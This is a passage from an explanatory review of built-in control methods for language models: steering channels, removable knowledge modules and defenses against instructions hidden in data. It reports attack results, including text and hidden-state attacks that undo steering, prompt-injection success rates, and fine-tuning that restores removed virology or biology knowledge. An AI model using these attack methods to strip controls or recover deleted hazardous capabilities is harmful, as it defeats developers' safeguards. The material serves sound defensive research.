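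Most of these models use a router to save compute, so steering through it is a post-hoc intervention that happens to benefit from the architecture. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) reports that a method of this kind consistently outperformed both the unmodified models and supervised fine-tuning, without training or added inference overhead. This is compatible with Lasy and colleagues' finding that experts rarely specialize in one subject, because an expert can help with one domain while also serving others. Switching off such an expert would harm those other domains too.

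Some designs make experts more specialized to improve control. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) trained a GPT-2 model with 2,048 experts in every layer and steered it toward topics such as climate change and foreign politics. The researchers chose these examples by hand and acknowledged that many other experts had no such clear effect. As with Steerling's concepts, not every separate component provided useful control.

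Steering toward two experts at once can also weaken the effect of each. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studied a model that routes each token by comparing its hidden state with a central vector for each expert. Steering toward a time-related expert increased its target by 567%, and steering toward a geography expert in the same layer increased that expert's target by 44%. When both were steered together, the increases were only 41% for time and 35% for geography.

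When the researchers instead paired the time-related expert with a number-related one in a different layer, the two kept almost all of their separate effects, at 513% and 18% together compared with 567% and 19% alone. The experts' own outputs overlapped little. The interference came from the steering method, because adding one expert's central vector to the hidden state changes the scores of every expert in that layer. Hewitt's experiments showed that two steering vectors can fail in combination for no obvious reason. Here the researchers could use the architecture to trace the cause and identify a possible remedy, placing the controls in different layers.

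### Practice or architecture?

Ordinary models respond to steering vectors without being trained to, so the lack of practice that Madsen and colleagues blame for Steerling's early unresponsiveness can't be the whole explanation. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) followed two such models, each with about 7 billion parameters, through training and could roughly identify when each concept became steerable. One model needed a strength of about 10 for the clearest effect and the other about 3, so the response also depends on the model.

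In the one case where researchers changed nothing else about an ordinary model, practice nevertheless raised the concept score of Pythia's steering prompts by 1.16 points. That is more than MANCELLE's lead over LoRA in either comparison. MANCELLE had even more practice, because it received a signal with every segment of pretraining text. Its good results could therefore come from the separate channel, from learning to follow signals over hundreds of billions of tokens, or from both.

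One experiment suggests that MANCELLE's architecture contributes to its steerability. Splicing, which shuffles document continuations to make MANCELLE's signals more informative, strengthened steering in the 400-million-parameter version. But it appeared to weaken steering in ordinary models, which had no signal to explain the sudden changes of subject.

To settle the question, researchers would need to train four models on the same data: two with the built-in structure and two without, with one of each pair also trained to respond to steering. The matched studies don't include an ordinary model with this extra training. A developer could train one to respond to a fixed set of vectors, much as Guide Labs trained Steerling, or to steering prompts, as Castillo and colleagues trained Pythia. If it performed as well as the structured model, developers could add good steering to existing models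 with a relatively short round of training instead of repeating pretraining.

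## Does built-in control hold up under attack and further training?

The fine-tuned Pythia steered better than MANCELLE when nobody resisted, so the argument for a separate channel depends largely on how well it holds up when someone does. A customer of the company that avoids tenancy law can only write text, but someone who holds the weights can also train the model further or change its hidden states while it runs. MANCELLE's channel has done well against text, and removable modules have done well against a small amount of retraining. MANCELLE's channel offers little protection against direct changes to the hidden states.

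### Text written to undo the steering

Castillo and colleagues steered each model toward a concept, then let an attacker add text to the user's question to get a fluent reply without the concept. They tested 50 concepts with ten questions each and ran every method at the strength that best balanced expressing the concept with fluency. In the weakest attack, a language model read the steered replies and suggested up to eight counter-instructions. In a stronger one, the team trained an attacker model for each concept. In the strongest, the attacker had the model's weights and could optimize the added input, which was not limited to real words.

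The table gives the share of its concept score that each method kept, with the score after the attack in brackets.

| Model and control | Suggested counter-instructions | Trained attacker | Optimized input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, channel set from examples | 92% (1.23) | 96% (1.33) | 81% (1.06) |
| MANCELLE-3B, channel set from a description | 88% (1.02) | 98% (1.16) | 81% (0.97) |
| Pythia-2.8B, prompting after practice | 85% (1.41) | 69% (1.14) | 33% (0.56) |
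| Pythia-2.8B, control units listed in the prompt | 73% (0.92) | 82% (1.01) | 36% (0.44) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompting | 26% (0.32) | 22% (0.27) | 45% (0.56) |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompting | 19% (0.24) | 29% (0.35) | 34% (0.41) |

Unsteered replies score about 0.28, so the counter-instructions removed nearly all the steering effect from Qwen and SmolLM3. A single suggestion cut their scores by at least half, and the replies became more fluent as the concept disappeared. The percentages overstate how well steering held up for methods that had little effect to begin with. For example, difference of means on Qwen kept 84% of its score, but that score started at only 0.87 and fell to 0.73.

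The practiced Pythia still had the highest score after the mildest attack, but it fell behind MANCELLE as the attacks got stronger. Castillo and colleagues found that the trained attacker cut the score by at least half a point, without a similar loss of fluency, for 21 of the 47 concepts that the practiced Pythia could express and for 37 of 39 on Qwen. On MANCELLE, it did so for only 2 of 37 concepts with signals from examples and 1 of 33 with signals from descriptions. Pythia had practiced on the same steered replies, so that practice alone can't explain MANCELLE's resistance, but MANCELLE's much longer practice during pretraining might.

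Some of the gap between MANCELLE and Qwen is probably due to MANCELLE following instructions poorly, which would make it ignore counter-instructions too. In the matched comparison, MANCELLE-400M ended every text attack with a concept score between 1.25 and 1.50, while no method on the ordinary model of the same size ended above 0.83. But none of that model's methods had started above 0.91, so the two models kept similar shares of their scores. In a related experiment at this size, Castillo and colleagues found similar robustness in all their models and attributed it mainly to poor instruction-following. The optimized input is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the model understanding an instruction. MANCELLE-3B kept 81% of its score under that attack, and running it for four times as many steps made no difference.

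The tests also leave out some of what a company would face. They ran MANCELLE only at full strength, so they reveal little about weaker settings or unsteered use, where a user's words can still influence the channel indirectly. Each attack added one passage to one question, so the tests didn't cover drift over long conversations, which was one of the reasons for building the channel. Every attacker tried to remove a concept that the operator wanted, whereas the company faces customers who try to get a model to discuss tenancy law when it has been steered away from the subject.

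### Instructions hidden in data

A different test covers attacks like the hidden line in the résumé, which try to make the model obey text that it should only process. Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data, with the same models trained to rely on markers and an explanatory prompt. Averaged over the models, ASIDE reduced the success rate of hidden instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% in text tasks and from 15.3% to 8.8% in coding tasks. On two versions of a harder benchmark, the rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. ISE, which adds a learned vector, improved on the markers by at most 2 percentage points.

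The training data for these models included no examples of attacks, so a developer could presumably lower the rates further by adding some. With ASIDE alone, though, an employer's screening tool may follow more than a quarter of hidden instructions. The tests also covered only single exchanges.

Later comparisons are less favorable to ASIDE. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports that ISE beats it on Qwen3 against direct attacks, which don't come through a document or other outside data. The paper also recommends comparing ASIDE with other defenses by how much each improves on its own baseline, not by absolute scores, because Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned their own models from base versions. *Heads of Security* (2026) adapted ASIDE to models that reason before answering. This took several changes, such as rotating only external data and not the model's own replies. The resulting models were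 worse at calling tools, which an email assistant must do to act on what it reads.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) tests a related design, in which the application labels each piece of text by its origin, against attackers with full knowledge of the weights. Even when attackers ran 2,000 optimization steps against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the design cut their success by more than a factor of ten. This measured reduction is better evidence than the paper's argument that the protection follows from the architecture. No choice of words can change a label that the application assigns, but an attacker only needs to find text that the model obeys despite its label.

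### Retraining on a removed subject

The best-known weakness of post-hoc unlearning is that a little fine-tuning can restore what it seemed to remove. To test whether GRAM's modules do better, Roland and colleagues switched off a module, fine-tuned a copy of the model on a small fixed sample of the removed subject, and measured how much of the capability came back.

For the model trained on children's stories, the sample was 128 passages per removed topic. The scores below are compute ratios. A ratio of 1 matches an ordinary model, and a lower ratio in the last two columns means better removal.

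| Method | General stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Fully fine-tuned branches | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Post-hoc unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered model scores 0.78 on topics it never trained on, because a story about aliens shares most of its language with other stories. Filtering is therefore the useful baseline, and GRAM matches it closely. With MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text, the model regained almost all of its ability on that text. The LoRA branches had the lowest scores after fine-tuning, but they were also the worst of these methods on general stories, so their low scores may partly reflect a weaker model.

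The test on dual-use subjects was stricter. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the 800-million-parameter models on 512 passages per subject, or about half a million tokens, roughly 1.3% of the text on that subject in the original training data. They allowed up to 200 passes over this sample and kept the version that predicted the subject best. GRAM and the LoRA branches again held up about as well as filtering, but fine-tuning undid most of the unlearning.

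Resistance also improved with model size, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but this is partly due to the test's design. The sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew, so it fell from about a fifth of the original virology text for the smallest model to about 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues say they expected the smaller fraction to increase resistance.

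Shilov and colleagues asked how much text it takes to fully restore a removed capability. They used SGTM, which reserves part of the network for an unwanted subject, to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

| Method | Steps to full recovery | Biology tokens needed |
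|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filtering (biology and neighboring subjects) | 350 | 92 million |
| Weak filtering (biology only) | 325 | 85 million |
| Post-hoc unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |

The original data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Relearning the subject took roughly two-thirds of that amount after SGTM and about a tenth after RMU.

SGTM's general performance was slightly worse than that of the filtered models, which might have slowed its relearning. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general performance was about the same as SGTM's. SGTM still needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered model. But its biology loss fell faster at first, so the researchers infer that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

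### Suppressed or absent

Fine-tuning affects these methods differently because restoring stored knowledge can take less training than teaching new knowledge. Suppose an attacker's sample explains how herpesviruses lie dormant but doesn't mention influenza. An unlearned model may still have the facts about both in its weights and have only learned not to use them. Training on the herpesvirus passages can undo that and bring back the influenza facts as well. If the developer has deleted the only weights that held those facts, the model can learn only what the sample contains and whatever else it can infer.

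One of GRAM's settings, the auxiliary spread, provides a fairly direct test of this explanation. It is the chance that specialized text also updates the core. When Roland and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 in the story model, the score on removed topics after fine-tuning rose from 0.78 to 0.97, about the same as for unlearning. The researchers still switched off the modules, but the core had learned the topics too.

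A developer who checks only a model's predictions, without fine-tuning it, could mistake suppressed knowledge for knowledge that is gone. Roland and colleagues looked at individual words in a sentence about herpes latency and found that removing virology made words such as "latency" and "viral" harder to predict, while predictions of ordinary words stayed almost the same. Unlearning produced the same pattern as GRAM and the LoRA branches.

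MANCELLE's control doesn't have this protection. It depends on the decoder having learned to use the channel, and further training could presumably weaken that learned behavior because it is stored in the decoder's weights. Castillo and colleagues did not test the control against an attacker who retrains the model.

### Changes to the hidden states

The researchers tested an attacker who edits the hidden states during generation. The attacker subtracts a direction for the steered concept, which is ordinary activation steering with the sign reversed. Subtracting too much ruins any model's text, so they recorded the largest share of the concept score that the attack could remove while fluency stayed at 80% or more of its original level.

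An attack using a difference-of-means direction removed 39% of MANCELLE's concept score when the signal came from examples and 23% when it came from a description. In ordinary models, it removed 51–65% when the concept was controlled with difference-of-means vectors, 14–28% with vectors found by a linear probe, 35–43% with LoRA and 10–16% with prompting. A second way of finding the direction removed 15% from MANCELLE in both cases, again within the range for post-hoc methods. MANCELLE's channel therefore gave no clear advantage against this attack. Prompting was among the hardest methods to undo this way, although it was the easiest to undo with text. The team did not run this attack on the two fine-tuned versions of Pythia.

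This result is unsurprising given the architecture. The text can't change the encoder's output, but the decoder has to add that output to its own hidden states, and an attacker with access to those states can subtract it.

Attackers can also target MANCELLE through an input that the ordinary models lack. MANCELLE stores extra vectors for each token, which feed directly into the attention steps of 14 layers. When the optimized attack could set these vectors freely, it reduced the concept score from 1.33 to 0.38. Castillo and colleagues left this result out of their main comparison because the other models have no such input. The attack's vectors also lay far outside the range of real tokens, so nobody could produce them by typing. When the team replaced the input from a milder attack with the nearest real tokens, MANCELLE kept 99% of its steering.

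These attacks matter mainly when a developer releases the weights. Anyone who runs the model can then set the control channel directly, so the channel protects an operator from users only while the operator hosts the model. Deleting a module is better suited to open release, because editing the hidden states can't reactivate a virology module whose weights are gone, although whatever the core learned about virology remains.

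### Larger budgets and later training

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that half a million tokens represents "a limited adversary", and they expect that much more data or compute would partly restore the capability even in filtered models. Their LoRA branches show what an attacker with more data could do. An adapter trained on about 40 million tokens of virology papers, mixed with general text, brings a model that had never trained on the subject to a compute ratio of about 0.95. The papers came from a public repository, so anyone with the weights could presumably repeat this on a GRAM model whose virology module the developer had deleted. Removal is still a substantial improvement over unlearning, because the attacker needs a real collection of text rather than a handful of examples, but it can't keep published knowledge out of a model that others are free to train.

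Researchers also don't know whether GRAM's separation survives instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say this training could either reinforce or erode the separation. One risk is that if the example conversations touch on virology while the module is off, the core has to learn whatever they contain. In a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues list instruction-tuning a GRAM model among the problems still to solve. The evidence for MANCELLE doesn't have this gap, because its attack tests came after it had become a chat model.

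The removal results also come from measuring how well models predict text, not what they can help someone do. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for tests of dangerous knowledge to be meaningful. A model might predict virology papers badly and still give useful answers to a few dangerous questions, or predict them fairly well and be no help.

### Working out or looking up what is missing

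A capable model may not need the deleted weights, because it could reason its way back to the missing knowledge, read about it in a document or search result, or keep learning after release. A reader raised this objection when Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues presented GRAM on the forum LessWrong. The reply was that the objection applies equally to data filtering, and that both remain useful. If a user feeds a hosted model large amounts of virology material, the developer can monitor and flag it before the model gives dangerous instructions. Making the model rederive the subject also takes more compute than letting it answer from memory.

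Shilov and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in SGTM. They expect it, like filtering, to fail when someone supplies the dangerous information in the prompt, and they present it as one of several layers of defense.

The reply works best for pasted documents on a hosted model. It doesn't help with open weights, where nobody is monitoring. It is also weaker against a model that reasons from general biology, since the input might contain nothing suspicious, so the developer would have to catch the problem in the model's reasoning or answer. The scaling results may already show a mild form of this problem. Larger GRAM models fall further behind an ordinary model of the same size on a removed subject, but as the Alignment Forum summary notes, they are still better at it in absolute terms than smaller ones. A developer who relied on the compute ratio alone could see removal improve with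 each new model while the public version became more capable in virology.

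## What the constraints cost in capability

Building control into a model can have four drawbacks. The model may predict text less well than an ordinary model trained with the same compute. It may do worse on benchmarks, which don't always move in step with prediction. It may need more parameters or more computation. And people have to label the data and write the training software. A design with a small drawback in one of these areas can have a large one in another.

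### Why a constraint can cost nothing

A constraint on a network's weights can't lower the minimum training loss, because the unconstrained network could also use any weights the constraint allows. In the earlier example of a single connection with a loss of (w − 3)², the lowest loss is 0, at w = 3. With the limit w² ≤ 1, the lowest loss is 4, at w = 1. A penalty can't lower the minimum training loss either, since the ordinary network could also use whatever weights minimize the combined objective.

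The limit doesn't reduce capability if one of the best settings already satisfies it. For example, w = 3 would still be allowed if the limit were w² ≤ 16. Large networks have many equally good settings, as the example of rotating the hidden states showed, so a constraint may affect only which of them training reaches.

A constrained model can even perform better than an unconstrained one. Training stops well short of the lowest possible loss, and a constraint may help the optimizer reach a lower loss in the time available. A constraint can also reduce loss on text the model hasn't seen. If new text favored w = 1.5, the constrained model's loss on it would be (1 − 1.5)² = 0.25, and the unconstrained model's would be (3 − 1.5)² = 2.25.

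The argument applies only within one family of networks. GRAM adds modules and MANCELLE adds an encoder, so both have settings that the ordinary network lacks. Experiments at equal compute are therefore needed to test whether either method reduces capability.

### Turning loss into compute

A loss of 3.03 instead of 3.00 sounds trivial, but late in training a model may need a lot of compute to make up the difference. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into compute ratios. They measure the ordinary model's loss about 100 times during training and fit a curve to the results:

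L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here, s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Inverting the curve gives the step at which the ordinary model reached a given loss. The compute ratio is the step at which the curve reaches the constrained model's final loss, divided by the step at which it reaches the ordinary model's final loss.

Suppose s₀ is 0, α is 0.1, and the ordinary model reaches a loss of 3.00 after 100,000 steps. A constrained model finishes at 3.03. The ratio is (3.00/3.03)^(1/0.1), or about 0.905, so the ordinary model reached 3.03 after about 90,500 steps. A 1% higher loss is therefore equivalent to wasting nearly 10% of the compute. If α were 0.05, the same difference would waste about 18%. The fitted curve keeps falling, so a model that beats the ordinary one gets a ratio above 1.

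Shilov and colleagues use a similar conversion for SGTM, but they fit their curve to the final losses of four ordinary models of different sizes, each trained on text in proportion to its size. A 5% penalty on their scale is therefore not quite the same as a ratio of 0.95.

### Modules and general ability

In the 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories and 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep. Separately filtered models scored 0.96 on both, and the margins of error overlap. Most of GRAM's small shortfall against an ordinary model would therefore have occurred with filtering too. The ordinary model's MLPs had 2,048 neurons, the same number as GRAM's core of 1,856 plus one active module of 192.

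At 800 million parameters, the core scored about 1 on general text, and with the virology module it scored about 0.98 on virology. Here the core was as wide as the ordinary model's MLPs, so the modules added parameters. Each module has 49.2 million, so one active module adds about 6% to the model, and all four add about 25% to what the developer has to store. Roland and colleagues shortened training slightly to keep the total compute equal.

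GRAM used a fifth as much training compute as the five filtered models. It saves compute only for a developer who wants several versions, because training it takes at least as much compute as training one ordinary model. LoRA adapters offer the same saving. Fully fine-tuned branches also use no more compute than a single training run, but the developer must store and serve five complete models.

When Roland and colleagues raised the number of modules in the story model from 4 to 20, the core did not get worse, and its score stayed at around 0.88. That is lower than the 0.94 in the main experiment, possibly because the special topics took up a fixed 20% of the training text, leaving less for general stories.

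### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

A capability loss that is negligible in a small model could grow with size. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. Its scores on general text and virology stayed close to those of filtered models, except that at 5 billion parameters it did better on virology than the trend predicted.

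The researchers attribute this to a software change. The 5-billion-parameter run used a corrected procedure for adding up gradients but kept the extra repetition of specialized text that had compensated for the old procedure, so its virology module learned more than intended. They expect that with better settings, results on virology would have matched those from filtering, and results on general text would have improved very slightly. They did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, so chance could also have affected the result.

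In a test at 200 million parameters with no extra repetition, correcting the batching procedure raised GRAM's score on general text from 0.94 to 0.99 and on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. Its score on removed subjects hardly changed. An ordinary model trained with the old procedure scored only 0.95 on general text and 0.76 on retained subjects, so most of the apparent loss in capability came from the batching procedure rather than the modules.

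When Anthropic described GRAM, it had not used the method in any production model and was not sure it ever would. It had also not tested the method at the scale of leading models or in a production training pipeline. The results so far do not show the penalty growing with model size, but leading models are far larger than 5 billion parameters.

### The cost to neighboring subjects

An average over general text can hide a serious loss in one area. Educational web pages make up 83% of the text in GRAM's training data, so a model could become noticeably worse at immunology with almost no change in its general score. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology from their 254-million-parameter model, they separately measured the losses in the neighboring subjects of medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

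The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | General knowledge | Neighboring subjects | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| Weak filtering (biology only) | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Strict filtering (biology and neighboring subjects) | −15% | 67% | 96% |

Higher figures are better only in the last column. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge is about 5%. The filtered models do better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps, with more general text in place of the biology. A developer who never intends to offer biology would therefore get a better general model from filtering than from SGTM, which uses part of its compute to learn a subject that the developer then deletes.

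The 38% penalty on neighboring subjects is the larger one. Weak filtering has a much smaller penalty, so the overlap between biology and medicine can't explain the full 38%. But weak filtering also keeps any biology in the medical articles. At any given level of performance on neighboring subjects, SGTM left the model with less biology knowledge than either form of filtering did.

SGTM would also give trusted users, such as vetted laboratories, a poor biology model. They would get the model before deletion, which an ordinary model could match on biology with 85% less compute. Loosening the rules about which weights biology text may update greatly improved this version and still allowed strong removal. GRAM's virology score of 0.98 suggests that a separate module, given enough capacity and training, can largely avoid the problem.

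Newer designs also lose less capability. When Shilov and colleagues applied the original form of gradient routing to the same Wikipedia data, the resulting model performed about as well as a weakly filtered model that had completed only 20% of its training. Discarding unwanted weight updates at the end, instead of blocking gradients inside the network, closed most of that gap.

### Guide Labs' fixed offset

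For named concepts, the main evidence comes from a large scaling study by Madsen and colleagues. They trained left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. They tried several model sizes at each compute budget (an IsoFLOP sweep), over a thousandfold range of budgets. This is the right kind of comparison because each model with the concept module has a counterpart that differs only in lacking it.

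They report that the module shifts the compute-optimal scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount for each kind of model, and conclude that "the cost of interpretability does not grow with scale". A fixed shift in an exponent isn't enough to support that conclusion. Compute-optimal exponents often describe how the best model size and amount of text grow with the compute budget. A shift in those exponents changes how a developer should divide compute between the two, but it doesn't measure how much loss the module adds.

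If the exponent instead describes how the loss falls, a fixed difference in exponents produces a penalty that grows with compute. Suppose an ordinary model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is compute, and the concept model's is proportional to C^(−0.049). If the two start out equal, the concept model's loss is about 0.7% higher after a thousandfold increase in compute. The ordinary model could reach that same loss with 0.87 times as much compute, so the penalty has grown from zero to 13% of the budget.

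A developer needs to know the difference in loss at the same compute for the largest models in the study, and whether that difference is growing.

The concept module's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, which complicates any such trend. The module stores one embedding per concept, so its parameter count grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the transformer's weight matrices grow with the square of that length. The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would fall below 1% in the largest models.

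The module's share of the parameters rises quickly as models get smaller. A model with hidden states one-eighth as long and half as many layers would have a transformer of about 60 million parameters. With the full concept library, its module would still have about 40 million, or 40% of the total. At equal compute, such a model would do badly partly because so much of its capacity went into the module. That handicap would shrink as models grew, so a curve fitted to the results would improve faster than one that measured only the effect of the constraint. Extrapolating the fitted curve could underestimate how much capability large models lose to the concepts.

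Madsen and colleagues checked one extrapolation from small models against the finished Steerling-8B, and it predicted the model's loss to within 0.11. That is accurate enough to help plan a training run but too imprecise to detect a modest penalty from the constraints. If a model's loss is 2.5 and falls as C^(−0.05), an improvement of 0.11 takes about two and a half times as much compute.

### What the residual buys

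Steerling avoids the strictest form of the constraint because it has a residual. Without it, every hidden state passed to the output layer would have to be a weighted sum of at most 160 concept directions, 32 known and 128 unknown. The best achievable training loss could then only stay the same or rise, because a constraint removes possible solutions and adds none.

Guide Labs keeps the residual in the finished model, which improves predictions but reduces control somewhat. This tradeoff may become more favorable with scale, since larger models in the scaling study routed more of each prediction through concepts and less through the residual.

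### Benchmarks without a matched model

Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence that an interpretable model can be competitive. The result does show that the concept module doesn't severely reduce the capability of a model of this size.

The comparison can't show how much the concept module reduces capability. The other models differed from Steerling in their training text, recipes and compute, and Steerling is a diffusion model, which may itself help or hurt performance. The module may have had no effect, with the shortfall due entirely to the smaller budget, or unusually good data may have made up for a substantial loss. Isolating the module's effect would require an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same 1.35 trillion tokens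 without concepts. Training that model would nearly double the cost of the project, which is presumably why such comparisons are usually limited to small models.

### MANCELLE's benchmark scores

Training loss is a poor measure of how much MANCELLE's control channel reduces capability, because the signals reveal part of the coming text, an advantage that disappears in normal use. Castillo and colleagues therefore compare benchmark scores.

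ChatCORE is the average score on six tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The table also gives the percentage of correct answers on four of them: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), MMLU, and HumanEval (programming).

| Model | ChatCORE | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | 0.317 | 55.0 | 42.4 | 35.0 | 14.0 |
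| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.338 | 59.6 | 41.4 | 38.6 | 15.2 |
| MANCELLE-400M | 0.154 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary model, 399M | 0.221 | 35.8 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 10.4 |
| Ordinary model, 286M | 0.213 | 37.4 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 11.0 |

At 3 billion parameters, the deficits are small. The gap on HumanEval is two problems out of 164, and each of the other three tests had only 500 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. MANCELLE scored slightly higher on the harder science questions.

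Castillo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to repeated training data. They had only about 54 billion tokens of labeled text and went through it nearly ten times, whereas Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens. Their explanation is plausible, because models usually learn less from repeated text than from new text. If they are right, the channel itself may reduce capability only slightly, and a larger labeled dataset would close the gap.

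Repetition can't explain much of the difference between MANCELLE-400M and the two ordinary models matched to it, because all three trained on the same documents for the same number of steps and went through the text between two and three times. MANCELLE-400M answered fewer than 25% of the questions correctly on each of the three multiple-choice tests, which is no better than guessing among four options. Nearly all of its ChatCORE score comes from a spelling test that its fine-tuning had covered.

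Decoder size isn't the reason either, since the smaller ordinary model has the same decoder. Splicing doesn't seem to be the reason, because models trained with and without spliced documents had similar benchmark scores. One remaining difference in the training settings is that the ordinary models used weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, and MANCELLE-400M did not. The team had also found that earlier versions of the 3B model could often identify an answer but failed to give the corresponding letter. The team added training data to fix this, but a smaller model might still have had the problem, and a score of 20.8% on MMLU is what one might expect if some replies contained no valid letter.

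The 400-million-parameter comparison gives the best evidence that MANCELLE's training makes a model easier to steer, and also the clearest sign that it reduces capability. The good results at 3 billion parameters make it less likely that this loss is inherent in the design, but they come from a less tightly controlled comparison.

The channel also makes the model larger. MANCELLE-400M has 126 million more parameters than the ordinary model with the same decoder, about 30% of MANCELLE-400M's total, all in the encoder and the attention steps that read from it. The added computation should be proportionally smaller, because the encoder usually processes at most a few dozen control units for every 250 or so tokens of text.

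### The price of sparse weights

Of these designs, weight sparsity needs by far the most compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that their models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

Much of the extra computation comes from the training method, which updates every weight before zeroing most of them. If 1 weight in 1,000 survives, a network with 10 million nonzero weights takes about as much computation to train as a dense network with 10 billion. Running the network could in theory take much less computation, because a zero weight contributes nothing. But the chips that run language models are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a matrix save little.

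Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely to reach the capability of leading systems. Better software and hardware could reduce the extra compute they need, but even after a tenfold improvement, a sparse model would need at least ten times as much compute as a dense one.

The trade-off between capability and interpretability improves with size, since a wider network with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both. But the team had not managed to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and each increase in size requires training a much larger network than the finished model seems to need.

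### Paying for labels

Labeling MANCELLE-3B's training text with Gemma took 5–10% of the compute, and the compressed dataset was 2.7 terabytes. Labeling took that little compute only because the team reused the same text. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labeling enough text to train without repetition would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

The team repeated its data to reduce the number of labels it needed, and the repetition may have lowered the benchmark scores. A fair estimate of the channel's drawbacks has to include either the expense of labeling more data or any drop in scores from the repetition.

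Labeling should add a smaller share of compute for larger models. A 4-billion-parameter labeler uses the same compute to read a token whatever model later trains on it, while the compute needed to train on that token grows roughly in proportion to the new model's size. For a model ten times as large as MANCELLE-3B, labeling would add about 5% to pretraining compute instead of 50%, if the same labeler were good enough. A developer can also reuse the labels for later models, as Guide Labs could with Steerling's concept labels.

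Labeling the data for GRAM took almost no work in the experiments, because the labels came from the source of each document. For example, all the virology text came from a biomedical repository. On ordinary web text, a developer would need a classifier, and good ones are hard to build. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. Using it as a filter would remove more than 8% of the training data, most of it harmless.

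Missing labels weaken modules less than they weaken filtering. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. On unlabeled text, GRAM activated and updated every part of the network. With the modules off, its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA adapters, which had to treat the unlabeled text as general. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering with the same incomplete labels scored 0.99. Filtering with perfect labels scored only 0.92, probably because some of what a model learns from specialized text also helps with general text.

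The likely explanation is that a module that has begun to specialize attracts further learning on the same subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, using SGTM to try to isolate the Spanish. The training data included 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After the researchers deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. In tests on models of up to 64 million parameters, larger models had less of this leakage.

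So a developer may be able to use fewer labels by accepting a small loss of general ability. The engineering work is harder to avoid, because GRAM needs a separate optimizer for each module and software that keeps their gradients apart within every batch. The 200-million-parameter test shows how much damage a mistake there can do.

### A cost for each use

Steering a model after training leaves its capability intact until someone applies the steering. The model then loses some capability in the steered replies, and how much depends on the method.

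Castillo and colleagues compared the methods at the strength that best balanced expressing the concept with fluency. On Qwen2.5-3B, replies scored 0.85 out of 2 for fluency when steered with a difference-of-means vector, 1.57 with prompting and 1.63 with LoRA. On SmolLM3-3B, the scores were 0.95, 1.46 and 1.51. Even at a well-chosen strength, the steering vectors therefore produced much less fluent text than prompting or LoRA, and they usually expressed the concept less strongly.

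Building control into a model doesn't prevent steering from reducing quality. MANCELLE's fluency under steering was 0.90, about the same as Qwen's with a steering vector, though MANCELLE is a weaker model and expressed the concepts much more strongly. Its quality also fell somewhat when the team turned the steering on. A built-in control channel can therefore reduce a model's capability during pretraining and lower the quality of each steered reply.

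Whether built-in constraints or steering reduces capability more depends on how often the control is used. If a company steers 10 replies in every 1,000, a steering vector makes those 10 worse and doesn't affect the other 990. A model whose built-in constraints weaken its general ability may be slightly worse at all 1,000. If the company steers every reply, as it might to keep its assistant from discussing tenancy law, the vector also makes every reply worse. Editing the weights reduces capability permanently too, and the loss can grow as edits accumulate.

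A prompt is the company's cheapest option as long as customers don't try to defeat it. But a developer worried about virology needs to remove the knowledge itself. The realistic alternative to a removable module is a second model trained on filtered data, and a few percent of one training run is a small amount of compute compared with a second run.

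## Can developers choose the controls in advance?

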